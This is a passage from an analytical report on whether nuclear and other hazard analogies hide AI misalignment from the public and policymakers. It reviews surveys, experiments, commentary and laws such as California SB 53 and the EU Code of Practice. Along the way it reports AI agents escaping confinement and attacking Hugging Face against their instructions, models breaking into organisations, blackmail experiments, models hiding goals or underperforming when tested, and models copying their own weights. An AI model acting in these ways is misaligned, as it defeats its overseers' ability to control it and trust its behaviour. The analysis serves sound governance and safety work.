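A list of concerns also introduces loss of control to people who might never have thought of it. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided this by asking AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The University College London team received 4,260 usable surveys in June and July 2024, and 3,718 included an answer.

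No single worry dominated in the answers. The team classed 10.6% of them as malicious use, 9.9% as misuse, 4.0% as alignment and control, and 3.4% as existential risk. They defined "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use, including carelessness, so only "malicious use" requires intent to harm.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and stress how few put existential risk first. But the size of that minority depends on how one groups the answers. The categories of alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI and disempowerment add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The true share may be lower, since one answer could fall into up to three categories. Adding fraud and manipulation would also make the malicious use group larger.

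A count of people's worries does not show whether they have overlooked misalignment. One researcher, whose answer was counted as a worry about malicious use, wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and gave the film computer HAL 9000 as an example. The researcher worried instead about how people would use much less intelligent systems. They had considered an AI system acting on its own and judged it the smaller danger, but their answer was counted the same way as one from somebody who had never considered it.

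Only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey, and they may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't. The survey also took place two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

American voters seem readier than these researchers to believe that AI could end humanity, though the questions differ too much for a direct comparison. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument* from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The 25% in the title thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. "Don't care" is harsh, because someone who puts the cost of living and health care first may still care about AI.

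The published figures do not show how these voters thought extinction would happen. Some may have imagined a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, and others a system that nobody could switch off. Jain argues that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. The attack on Hugging Face, about a month after the poll, could have changed how many voters worry about AI and whether they think the danger comes from AI systems or from people.

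None of these surveys can show that hazard analogies shaped the answers, because none compares people who had heard the analogies with similar people who had not. Suppose 60% of people who have heard AI compared to nuclear weapons worry most about misuse. If 60% of everyone else does too, the analogy probably makes no difference, but a survey that doesn't ask what people have heard can't show whether the two groups differ. Asking would help only a little, because people who read about AI and nuclear weapons probably differ from other people in many ways.

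A simpler explanation for the public's ranking is also possible: many people have received a scam message or seen a fake video, while few have dealt with an AI system that resisted being switched off. Autonomous weapons came sixth, below jobs and the concentration of power, though one might expect weapons to be near the top if the bomb comparison had shaped the ranking.

### What readers of the nuclear comparison said

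Better evidence comes from people who had just read a hazard comparison. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed 1,101 Americans the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, pandemics and nuclear war. It asked whether they agreed and why, then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed.

The most common objection, in 36% of the explanations, was that other problems mattered more. Many who raised it mentioned the comparison, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". They had taken the comparison as a claim about the severity of the danger, as Hendrycks intended, and thought it was exaggerated.

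Some respondents thought about how the harm would happen. One called AI "a tool that can be used for harm", and another thought governments that used AI against their own people were a much greater danger than a rogue AI. Much as the critics would expect, one wrote that AI has "damaging power so it does need to be controlled, like nuclear weapons". But another objected that pandemics and nuclear war were more dangerous than "AI taking over", although the statement contains nothing about a takeover.

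Others gave similar answers. Rethink Priorities found that about 30 people (8.8% of the explanations) said AI would remain under human control, about 17 (5.0%) said it was not capable of causing harm, often because it lacked feelings or autonomy, and about 10 (2.9%) dismissed the worry as science fiction. Some people may be counted more than once. Many of them had evidently imagined an AI system acting against people and rejected the idea, including one who asked why nobody could simply shut off the computer.

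These replies count against the strongest form of the critics' claim. These readers still thought of loss of control after reading a sentence that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. They found it implausible, and a different analogy would not necessarily have answered their objections. The respondent who asked about the off switch, for example, needed an explanation of why a system might interfere with it.

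The replies are weaker evidence about everyone else. Most of the 342 explanations gave no view of how AI would cause harm, so their writers may never have considered misalignment. Rethink Priorities did not sort the explanations of people who agreed with the statement, whom the comparison is most likely to have persuaded. It also had no control group that read the statement without the mention of pandemics and nuclear war. It cautions that the reasons people give may not be the real source of their opinions.

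### The comparisons people choose themselves

A speaker who drops the bomb comparison leaves listeners to supply their own images. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected such images from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 for *From tools to thieves*. They asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and analysed 11,790 answers. They grouped the answers with software, then refined the groups by hand.

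The most common metaphors were a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). None of the 20 main groups of metaphors was a bomb, a pathogen, emissions or a cigarette. This is unsurprising because the question was about how AI works, and few people would answer it with something whose main feature is the damage it does. The study therefore cannot show how often people use hazard analogies when they think about AI's dangers.

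The counts that Cheng and colleagues give do show which other comparisons a bomb analogy would compete with. About 35% of the answers compared AI to a tool, a search engine, a computer, a library or a mirror, none of which pursues a goal. About 33% compared it to something that pursues goals, or that people usually imagine as pursuing them: an assistant, a robot, a genie, a child, a teacher, a friend, an animal, a god, a character from folklore or a thief. The division is rough, and the brain could go in either group.

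During the study, the share of metaphors that made AI seem human rose by 34%. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while those to computers and search engines became less common. If that trend has continued, fewer people now start out seeing AI as a passive object, and a speaker who compares AI to a bomb may be leading listeners who saw it as an agent to see it as a hazard instead.

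But the agents people chose were mostly friendly. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to score how warm each metaphor was, and of the 20 groups of metaphors, only the thief scored as cold on average. People who compared AI to a child often mentioned how it learns, and those who chose a genie mentioned what it can do. A few saw a threat, including one who wrote of a "tame wolf" that could be dangerous. Someone who thinks of AI as a helpful assistant accepts that it can work towards a goal, but has no particular reason to think the goal might be wrong.

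### Describing AI as an agent or as a tool

If hazard analogies hide misalignment by making AI seem passive, describing AI as an agent might make misalignment easier to see. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* *Anthropomorphic language* is wording that gives an AI system human capacities or makes it the doer of an action, and many critics have blamed it for misleading the public.

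Hou and colleagues took published articles and wrote two versions of each, keeping the facts the same. One version described the AI system as acting and used verbs that suit people, as in "AI is crafting content". The other described people using the system and chose more mechanical verbs, as in "AI is being used to produce content". The first version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

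Some articles were about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. This made four packets of three articles each, seven or eight pages in all. A fifth packet contained unaltered articles about the dangers of AI. Participants answered questions about AI, read a randomly chosen packet, then answered more questions. Hou and colleagues recruited 900 Americans without a background in computing between January and May 2026, and analysed the answers of 815. Participants had to get at least seven of nine comprehension questions right to be included.

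Hou and colleagues analysed the results with *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the results were seven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made the kind of difference the researchers had specified in advance. They treated anything below 3 as inconclusive and anything above 10 as strong evidence.

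With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For agreement that people might lose control of AI, the Bayes factor was 7.1 in favour of no effect. The change in agreement differed by only 0.03 points on a five-point scale between readers of the agent wording and readers of the tool wording. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

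The questions about blame are just as relevant, because the critics expect people to look for a human culprit. Participants read short cases in which AI had contributed to harm, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility. Before reading the articles, all five groups on average ranked the user first and the AI system last. The agent wording did not shift blame towards the AI system, with a Bayes factor of 7.3 in favour of no effect.

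The rankings are weak evidence that people blame the user by habit, even without a hazard analogy, because every case involves either misuse or an error. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong information about allergies, and in another somebody deliberately uses AI to spread false news. Blaming a person is often right in such cases. None of the cases includes a system that pursues an unwanted goal, so the rankings do not show what participants would make of an AI system that attacked a company nobody had told it to attack.

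The main result counts against the idea that a few verbs determine whether people worry about losing control of AI, but it doesn't show that the verbs have no effect at all. Hou and colleagues had defined a small but meaningful effect as about half a point on a five-point scale, so a difference of a twentieth of a point would look much like none. They also measured opinions right after a single reading. Somebody who reads such wording every day for years might respond differently, and even a small change could matter across a population.

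An analogy also suggests more to readers than a verb does. "AI is crafting content" presents the system as the one acting, but it doesn't evoke a familiar story about who decides, who is to blame or what to do about it. Comparing AI to a bomb or a disloyal employee does, and readers can use that story to fill gaps in their understanding of AI, as Gentner's theory describes. Analogies could therefore have a large effect even if the choice of verb has none.

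Research on crime suggests that this is possible. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read about crime as a virus infecting a city were more inclined to favour rehabilitation, while those who read about it as a beast preying on the city were more inclined to favour punishment. This contrast between a hazard and an agent is close to the one the critics need. But people already know a good deal about crime and have long argued about punishment. The experiments also tested which remedy people preferred, so readers may have taken a remedy from the metaphor without changing their minds about what causes crime.

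### Articles about the dangers

The fifth packet in the experiment included a hazard analogy. Its first article, from the Center for AI Safety, describes how a Soviet officer prevented the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962, and warns that AI may soon rival nuclear weapons in power. It then discusses "rogue" AI systems that might seek power and behave differently when tested. The second article, about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, mentions both bad actors and systems that learn unexpected behaviour. The third, Anthropic's account of its blackmail experiments, compares AI systems to disloyal employees.

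Hou and colleagues tested whether a single reading session could change opinions at all, and it did. After reading the packet, participants thought AI was worse for society by 0.40 points on a five-point scale (Bayes factor above 147,000), and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor 37). In the other four groups, both measures rose slightly.

We would expect readers who understood the danger of deceptive systems to have less confidence in testing. The first article compares an AI system that hides its goals during tests to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests. But the survey asked how far testing could prevent harmful use, false statements and unexpected outcomes, so a reader who thought only of criminals misusing AI might also have reported less confidence.

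Hou and colleagues found the packet's effect on views about loss of control inconclusive. They compared participants' answers before and after, but the later questions contained stronger claims. Beforehand, participants considered whether people might rely too much on AI or find it harder to override. Afterwards, they considered whether people might be unable to turn it off. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the claims were stronger.

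| What participants read | People | Change in agreement about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, agent wording | 175 | −0.29 |
| Language models, tool wording | 162 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, agent wording | 191 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, tool wording | 190 | −0.69 |
| Dangers of AI | 97 | −0.14 |

Since every group answered the same questions, it is fairer to compare the groups with one another. Agreement fell least among people who had read about the dangers. It fell by about 0.2 points less than among people who had read about language models, and about 0.6 points less than among those who had read about recommendation systems. The smaller gap might be partly chance, with only 97 people in the group, but the larger one is hard to explain that way. The articles about the dangers probably made their readers more worried about losing control than they would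 otherwise have been.

The subject of an article also seems to have mattered more than its wording. Agreement fell by about 0.37 points more after articles on recommendation systems than after articles on language models. Perhaps reading about how Netflix suggests films makes it harder to believe that nobody could switch off AI.

These results don't isolate the effect of the nuclear comparison, because readers met it along with rogue systems, bad actors and disloyal employees, and no group read the same articles without it. The packet does suggest that people can still learn about misalignment when an article makes a nuclear comparison and then explains misalignment, though someone who sees only a headline about AI and the bomb gets no such explanation. The comprehension questions asked how an AI system might seek power and what it means for its goals to drift, and 97 of the 100 readers scored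 well enough to stay in the analysis.

Participants also described pictures of a person talking to a chatbot, one before reading and one after. Those who had read about the dangers used more anthropomorphic language the second time. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but their Bayes factor is 2.7, below their own threshold of 3, and the two pictures were different.

### Arguments about tools and about agents

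For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace and Nathan Young surveyed about 570 Americans in four polls. They asked each person how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, showed them one of 11 arguments, and asked again.

In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human activities getting out of control. They included "catastrophic tools", in which AI helps people develop other dangerous technologies. Arguments about dangerous new agents, such as "competent non-aligned agents" and AI as a "second species", raised them less.

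People may find it easier to believe in a dangerous tool than in a dangerous agent. This would fit the replies to Rethink Priorities from people who could not see why anyone would fail to control AI. If so, a speaker who only wants to alarm an audience might do better to compare AI to a bomb than to describe a rogue AI, even if the speaker is worried about rogue AI.

The poll is too small to support much of this. With 500 people and 11 arguments, about 45 people saw each argument. If 20% of them raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, nine people went up and seven went down, so two or three people could change the order of the arguments. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy". Another reason for caution is that people rated the control argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, as the third most compelling reason to think that AI threatened humanity.

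Including counterarguments also made a large difference. In the first poll, which presented each argument with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. People's reactions to an analogy may likewise depend on whether they also hear counterarguments.

Even a larger version of this poll would not answer the critics' question, because it measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was, not what they thought would cause it. A reader could raise their estimate from 10% to 20% after reading the argument about a second species and still picture a terrorist as the cause.

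### What a direct test would need

None of these studies gave some people a hazard analogy and others an agent analogy, and then asked what would cause the harm. Researchers could do this simply by randomly assigning people to read one of three versions of the 2023 statement: the original, one that replaces pandemics and nuclear war with a comparison to an agent, and one with no comparison. The third version matters because if people think of misuse whichever version they read, the hazard analogy isn't the cause.

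The first question should be open, such as "How do you think this would happen?" A list of possible causes would remind people of misalignment, and the researchers want to know whether people think of it unprompted. Coders who didn't know which version a person had read could then sort the answers into misuse, accident, misalignment and no clear cause. A follow-up question about what to do would show whether any difference in the causes people named affected the remedies they wanted.

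If the effect is fairly large, such a test would need about as many people as Hou and colleagues recruited. Suppose 30% of people who read no comparison describe an AI system acting on its own, while 20% of those who read the nuclear comparison do. Researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the nuclear comparison lowered the share only to 25%, they would need about 1,250 in each group for the same chance.

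They would also have to ask what participants already knew, since Ghilani and colleagues found a larger effect among people who knew less. If most participants had read about the attack on Hugging Face, the nuclear comparison could look harmless even if it misleads people who hadn't heard of the attack.

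## How do hazard analogies affect what commentators and governments propose?

Commentators and company heads who warn about AI usually recommend remedies too, so their articles show which dangers those remedies would address. Four pieces published between June and September 2026 compare AI to nuclear weapons. All four writers knew that AI systems might act on their own, so readers can check whether that knowledge affected the remedy in each piece.

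### Gibbons on command and safety

In a September article in War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons examines where the nuclear analogy works and where it fails. She first compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, to the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a dangerous model. She expects the harm from a release to come from malicious users, who might develop biological weapons, attack infrastructure or manipulate markets. She wants outside oversight and rules that apply to every company.

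In this comparison, the executive is like the president, and releasing a model is like launching a missile. A launched missile needs no further decision, but a released model does, and Gibbons assigns that decision to a malicious user. The executive and the user therefore both make choices in the analogy, but the AI system makes none.

She then turns to what the US Department of Defense calls "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. She explains that the weapons must not get into the wrong hands or be launched inadvertently. These failures are roughly misuse and accident. Neither category covers a system that looks for a way out of its confinement, because nuclear weapons don't do that. Yet her main example of poor surety in AI is the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents did find a way out.

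Gibbons says OpenAI should have contained the agents, and that the case shows their "motivation and organization". Her next sentence begins, "Imagine if a bad actor assigned a more nefarious task". This move to misuse looks natural because, in her version, the agents go to great lengths to finish the task they were given. She leaves out that they had instructions to use only one specified flaw, and that they often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. Who gives the orders is the main worry if a system carries them out too energetically, but changing that person does not solve the problem if the system breaks its orders.

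Gibbons does discuss misalignment in the article, predicting that companies will struggle to prevent "misaligned actions" because they want to spread the technology quickly. She recommends stricter test environments, later releases and strict limits on AI systems that improve themselves, all of which would help against a misaligned system. None of these measures would change what the agents try to do. A developer might do that by no longer rewarding them in training for getting around limits. The bomb analogy could explain why she leaves this out, since a warhead has no aims to change. But a policy writer might leave training to the engineers whatever analogy she used.

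### Rogue agents and new owners

The gap between danger and remedy is wider in the newsletter of Ivo Daalder, who has written about weapons and arms control for decades. *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* responds to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Under the heading "Agents Go Rogue", Daalder says this should worry readers more than any expert's warning. He later stresses that the technology had shown what it could do "unprompted".

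But his remedies are mostly about who owns AI. Governments do not let private companies own nuclear weapons, so he asks why they let companies own a technology that may be as dangerous. He suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic so that people could control the technology's "ultimate use", though he admits the idea sounds outlandish.

After the sale, the EU would own the same models, and they would presumably do the same things in the same badly configured tests. Daalder himself presents Anthropic as a company founded to put safety first, so by his account the models already had a well-meaning owner. A public owner could still help indirectly. Daalder argues that developers hurry because each fears a less careful rival, and the EU might be willing to fall behind, but its rivals would still be racing. His own precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946, illustrates the difficulty. It would have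 put all atomic energy under international control, and he thinks it failed because it asked the United States to give up its advantage on a promise that everyone else would too.

He takes part of his case from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI systems may eventually look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". Axios covered the essay on 10 June in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

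For now, though, Amodei prefers to compare AI to cars, airplanes and drugs. He wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation. Independent testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's release. The plan he bases on aviation therefore covers loss of control.

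In this essay, Amodei compares AI with planes when he proposes testing it, but his comparisons with nuclear weapons mainly accompany proposals to deny it to enemies. In a footnote about why the later stage might need stricter rules, his example is biological attackers, who have a strong advantage over defenders. When he returns to nuclear weapons in a section on geopolitics, his first remedy is to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them away from adversaries, though he also wants allied countries to coordinate on the risks of autonomous AI.

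The nuclear comparison also became stronger as other writers repeated it. Daalder first reports, accurately, that AI "may be approaching" the nuclear stage, but later writes that Amodei calls the technology "comparably dangerous", as if it had already reached that stage. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian-language account of a Foreign Affairs article, also says Amodei describes the most powerful models as nuclear materials, without mentioning a later stage. Both pieces tell readers how dangerous he thinks AI could become, but neither mentions the test he proposes to check whether people can control it.

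### Matches that light themselves

Kluth reaches misalignment by following nuclear metaphors until they no longer fit. After Oppenheimer's scorpions, he turns to the strategist Thomas Schelling, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on game theory. Schelling imagined two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to start a fire that would kill them both, but each can frighten the other by making a fire more likely.

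Kluth says Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches describes a loss of control, and applies it to the race between AI developers. Schelling's enemies lose control of a quarrel, and the danger passes if both put their matches away. People can also lose control of an AI system itself. Two governments that trusted each other completely could still build one together and find that neither could switch it off.

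Kluth seems to notice the problem, because he changes Schelling's picture of the room until little of it is left. Now that AI agents help to build their successors, he writes, it is as though the matches were making sparks on their own and building new matches, and then flame throwers. He then says outright that Cold War metaphors break down when "the AI models themselves become players", because AI does not automatically share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. He calls for people to stay involved in decisions and for AI development to go no faster than human speed. He also wants Washington and Beijing to slow down together and each verify that the other is doing so.

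Kluth's other metaphor, the nuclear sword of Damocles, fits less well. John F. Kennedy said that humanity lived under this sword, hanging by a thread that could be cut by accident, miscalculation or madness. Kluth likens the madness to AI agents going rogue, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face left orderly reasoning about what they were trying to gain. Someone who expects madness may look for erratic behaviour and overlook a system that works steadily towards something nobody wanted.

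Kluth's column is good evidence against the idea that nuclear metaphors stop people from thinking about misalignment. Gibbons and Daalder fit a weaker version of the critics' claim, that a writer can describe AI systems acting on their own and then recommend remedies designed for something that can't act on its own. A few chosen texts can illustrate such an effect, but they are not enough to measure it. Articles that mention both bombs and rogue agents may be unusual, and a specialist in arms control would probably think of ownership and treaties even without comparing AI to a bomb.

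### What inspectors would look at

Governments have mostly used the nuclear comparison to propose institutions. OpenAI modelled its May 2023 proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI* reported that OpenAI's version would inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether the systems met safety standards and restrict their deployment.

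The idea has since reached heads of government. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called for mandatory tests and a possible new institution under the United Nations. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 22 who supported the call, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The institution could set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability, which the leaders did not specify.

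Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, explains that the IAEA's inspectors work inside the facilities that handle nuclear material, which is why the agency appeals to people who want more than general principles. He complains that the UN has no technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work, no arrangement for evaluating training runs and no shared system for reporting incidents across borders.

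Much of a nuclear inspector's work is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 200 and ships 150. It should have 550 left. If inspectors find only 525, they need to know where the other 25 went.

Inspectors could do similar calculations for computing. California's law on advanced AI, for example, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company has 30,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they would take about 96 days to reach that figure. If the company declares a training run of 20 days but its electricity records suggest 100, the inspectors have found a discrepancy to investigate. They could use the same method to enforce a rule about who may train very large models.

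A limit on who may build such models would help against misalignment as well as misuse, because there would be fewer systems to go wrong and more time to examine each one. But measuring the computing used in training doesn't show what a system is trying to do. Two companies could run the same number of chips for 96 days, and one might produce an accounts system that stops when a clerk tells it to, while the other produces one that draws on the credit line instead.

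To tell these systems apart, inspectors would have to test them or study how the companies trained them. The nuclear model is less help here because an AI system may behave better during an inspection, while uranium weighs the same whether or not it is inspected. Training records might reveal more. OpenAI found some of the causes of the Hugging Face attack by looking at which behaviour its training had rewarded, and an agency with the right to see such records could do the same before an attack.

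| What the agency does | Effect on misuse | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses large training runs | Leaves fewer developers for criminals to rob | Leaves fewer systems to go wrong |
| Counts chips and computing time | Exposes secret projects | Shows a system's likely size, but not its goals |
| Tests models before release | Shows what a criminal could do with them | Helps if the system does not recognise the test |
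| Collects incident reports | Shows how people abuse the models | Shows behaviour that tests missed |
| Keeps chips and models from hostile buyers | Protects directly | Does little about systems that approved developers run |

The measures in the last row are central to nuclear non-proliferation but would do the least about misalignment. Some of them could still be useful, because security that stops a thief from copying a model might also stop the model from copying itself out, provided the people who build it expect attempts from inside.

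Some recent proposals do call for barriers against the AI itself. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. They also want developers to keep the most advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Hinton and Bengio had both signed the 2023 statement that mentioned nuclear war, and signing it did not stop them from asking for these barriers.

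Someone proposing AI oversight can also switch to a different model institution while keeping much the same purpose. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, once cited the IAEA as a model. In July 2026 he proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the body would test models for cyber, biological and "deception" or agentic risks. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and later might have to pass the tests to sell in the United States.

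### The case against a non-proliferation model

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), two specialists in defence policy, think the nuclear model would fail even at keeping AI away from dangerous people. Their article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describes the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something everyone else needs. For nuclear weapons, this is plutonium or enriched uranium.

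The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. One Taiwanese company makes most of the best ones, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. But Horowitz and Kahn point to reports of large-scale smuggling into China and expect Chinese firms to catch up in time. They also note that better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Once a model exists, people can copy it indefinitely.

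Horowitz and Kahn also point to two differences between AI and nuclear technology. First, AI is useful in far more fields, and many advanced models are at least partly open source, so people can easily download and modify them. Second, the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas a country either has a nuclear bomb or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might one day give its creator a lasting lead, but they consider this unproven. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

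Their argument about chips is strong when the aim is to stop a terrorist from getting a model that already exists. It has less force against a plan to inspect the few companies that build the most capable systems, where the most dangerous cases of misalignment would probably appear first. Smuggled chips would undermine that plan if they allowed many more developers to reach the frontier, but if they only supplied second-rate developers, inspectors could still examine the leading ones.

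Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear analogy and insist that AI is "not a weapon at all", but their article does not discuss systems that pursue unwanted goals. Klyman and Piliero's list of ten differences also leaves out this problem. If writers who attack the analogy omit misalignment too, the analogy cannot be the only reason that people overlook it. People may overlook it simply because they think of AI as a tool.

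### What the law covers

If hazard analogies kept misalignment out of lawmakers' minds, one would expect it to be missing from laws about catastrophic risk. It isn't missing from the best-known American one. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, became law on 29 September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

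- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The first is help with misuse. The second could be misuse or misalignment, depending on why the model acted, and the third is a system escaping control, with no mention of anyone telling it to. According to AGORA's copy of the law, large developers must also plan for models that get around oversight inside the company. Developers must report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to undermine monitoring can also count, if the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside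 a test meant to provoke it.

The law does not define "loss of control", though, and its opening findings list the term among risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions". Although the law recognises misalignment, its thresholds are high enough that it could miss an early case. Nobody reported a death or injury from the attack on Hugging Face, so a similar attack would probably count under the law only if lawyers could show that the agents had deceived their developer and greatly increased the risk of catastrophe.

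European rules go further in some respects. Independent experts prepared the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission calls a "voluntary tool" for complying with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code's safety chapter must always assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control. The law firm BCLP notes that an appendix lists "misalignment with human intent" as a source of risk, along with a model's ability to evade human oversight.

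The definitions in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) are more specific still, and evidently reflect an expectation of threats from the model itself. Its definition of "deception" includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. Its definition of "insider threats" covers hostile operations by AI models as well as by disgruntled employees and industrial spies. It also says that a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, could be stolen by an outsider or by "the model itself".

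A developer that follows the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if the breach caused no deaths and less than a billion dollars of damage. It must also analyse the causes, including any way the model got around safeguards. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit this wording much more easily than California's, at least if a model on the European market was involved.

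These texts count against the strong form of the critics' claim, because lawmakers and their advisers wrote misalignment into rules in 2025, after years of prominent people comparing AI to nuclear weapons. The texts are weaker evidence about everyone else, because the experts who helped draft such rules already knew the idea. Officials also disagree about whether the rules are enough. In the week before the 400 scientists asked for a new international body, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report.

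## Which analogies with agents have been proposed instead?

Comparing an AI system to something that makes choices can help listeners imagine it making harmful ones. Writers have compared AI to rival species, Spanish conquistadors, genies, slaves, employees, guardians and tigers. In these comparisons, AI may compete with people, work for them, or be like their child or parent.

The comparisons also depict different problems. A system might have the wrong goal, obey an instruction too literally, hide its motives, or be indifferent to people in its way. An analogy that explains one of these problems well can be a poor guide to the others.

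### A second species

The fear that machines might displace people is older than the computer. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) recalled that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had predicted that machines might take control of mankind. In 1951 Alan Turing said that even if people kept machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

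The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared people with gorillas in his book *Superintelligence*. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and the fate of people might come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way, according to the Oxford Martin School's page about the book (2014). In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) called this the "gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to something more intelligent than themselves a few million years ago, and Russell imagined today's gorillas meeting and deciding that this had been a terrible idea.

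The "second species" argument, as Ngo (2020) called it in *AGI safety from first principles*, compares advanced AI to a species more capable than people. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.) AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* sets out the reasoning. People dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better. A species that did both better than people would dominate people, and advanced AI would in effect be such a species.

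The gorilla comparison is most useful for explaining indifference. According to a short Big Think interview, people have not conspired against gorillas and just don't care about them enough. A company that clears a forest wants the timber, and would clear it the same way if no gorillas lived there. This can help someone who asks why an AI system would hate people see that it could harm them without hating them.

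The second species argument explains much less about why that species would want anything harmful. Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, calls the argument "very far from airtight logic", although he often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. Ngo's longer version fills some of the gap with claims that don't come from the comparison with gorillas. He argues that training will reinforce the pursuit of goals and that some of those goals will grow in scope. They will conflict with human wishes, he says, because those wishes are complicated and developers lack adequate tools for shaping goals.

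AI Impacts lists three objections. People may owe their dominance more to culture, which lets them store and share knowledge, than to individual intelligence. Intelligence doesn't seem to bring dominance among other animals, since elephants are much cleverer than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Finally, powerful countries have rarely wiped out weaker ones, and most colonies eventually became independent.

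The objection about culture is weaker against AI than against a newly evolved ape. Russell expects machines to read everything people have ever written, so they would start with much of human culture instead of building their own. The point about colonies is harder to dismiss. It suggests that even a large difference in power can leave the weaker side alive and able to recover. But colonial rulers often needed the people they ruled, and an AI system might not need people.

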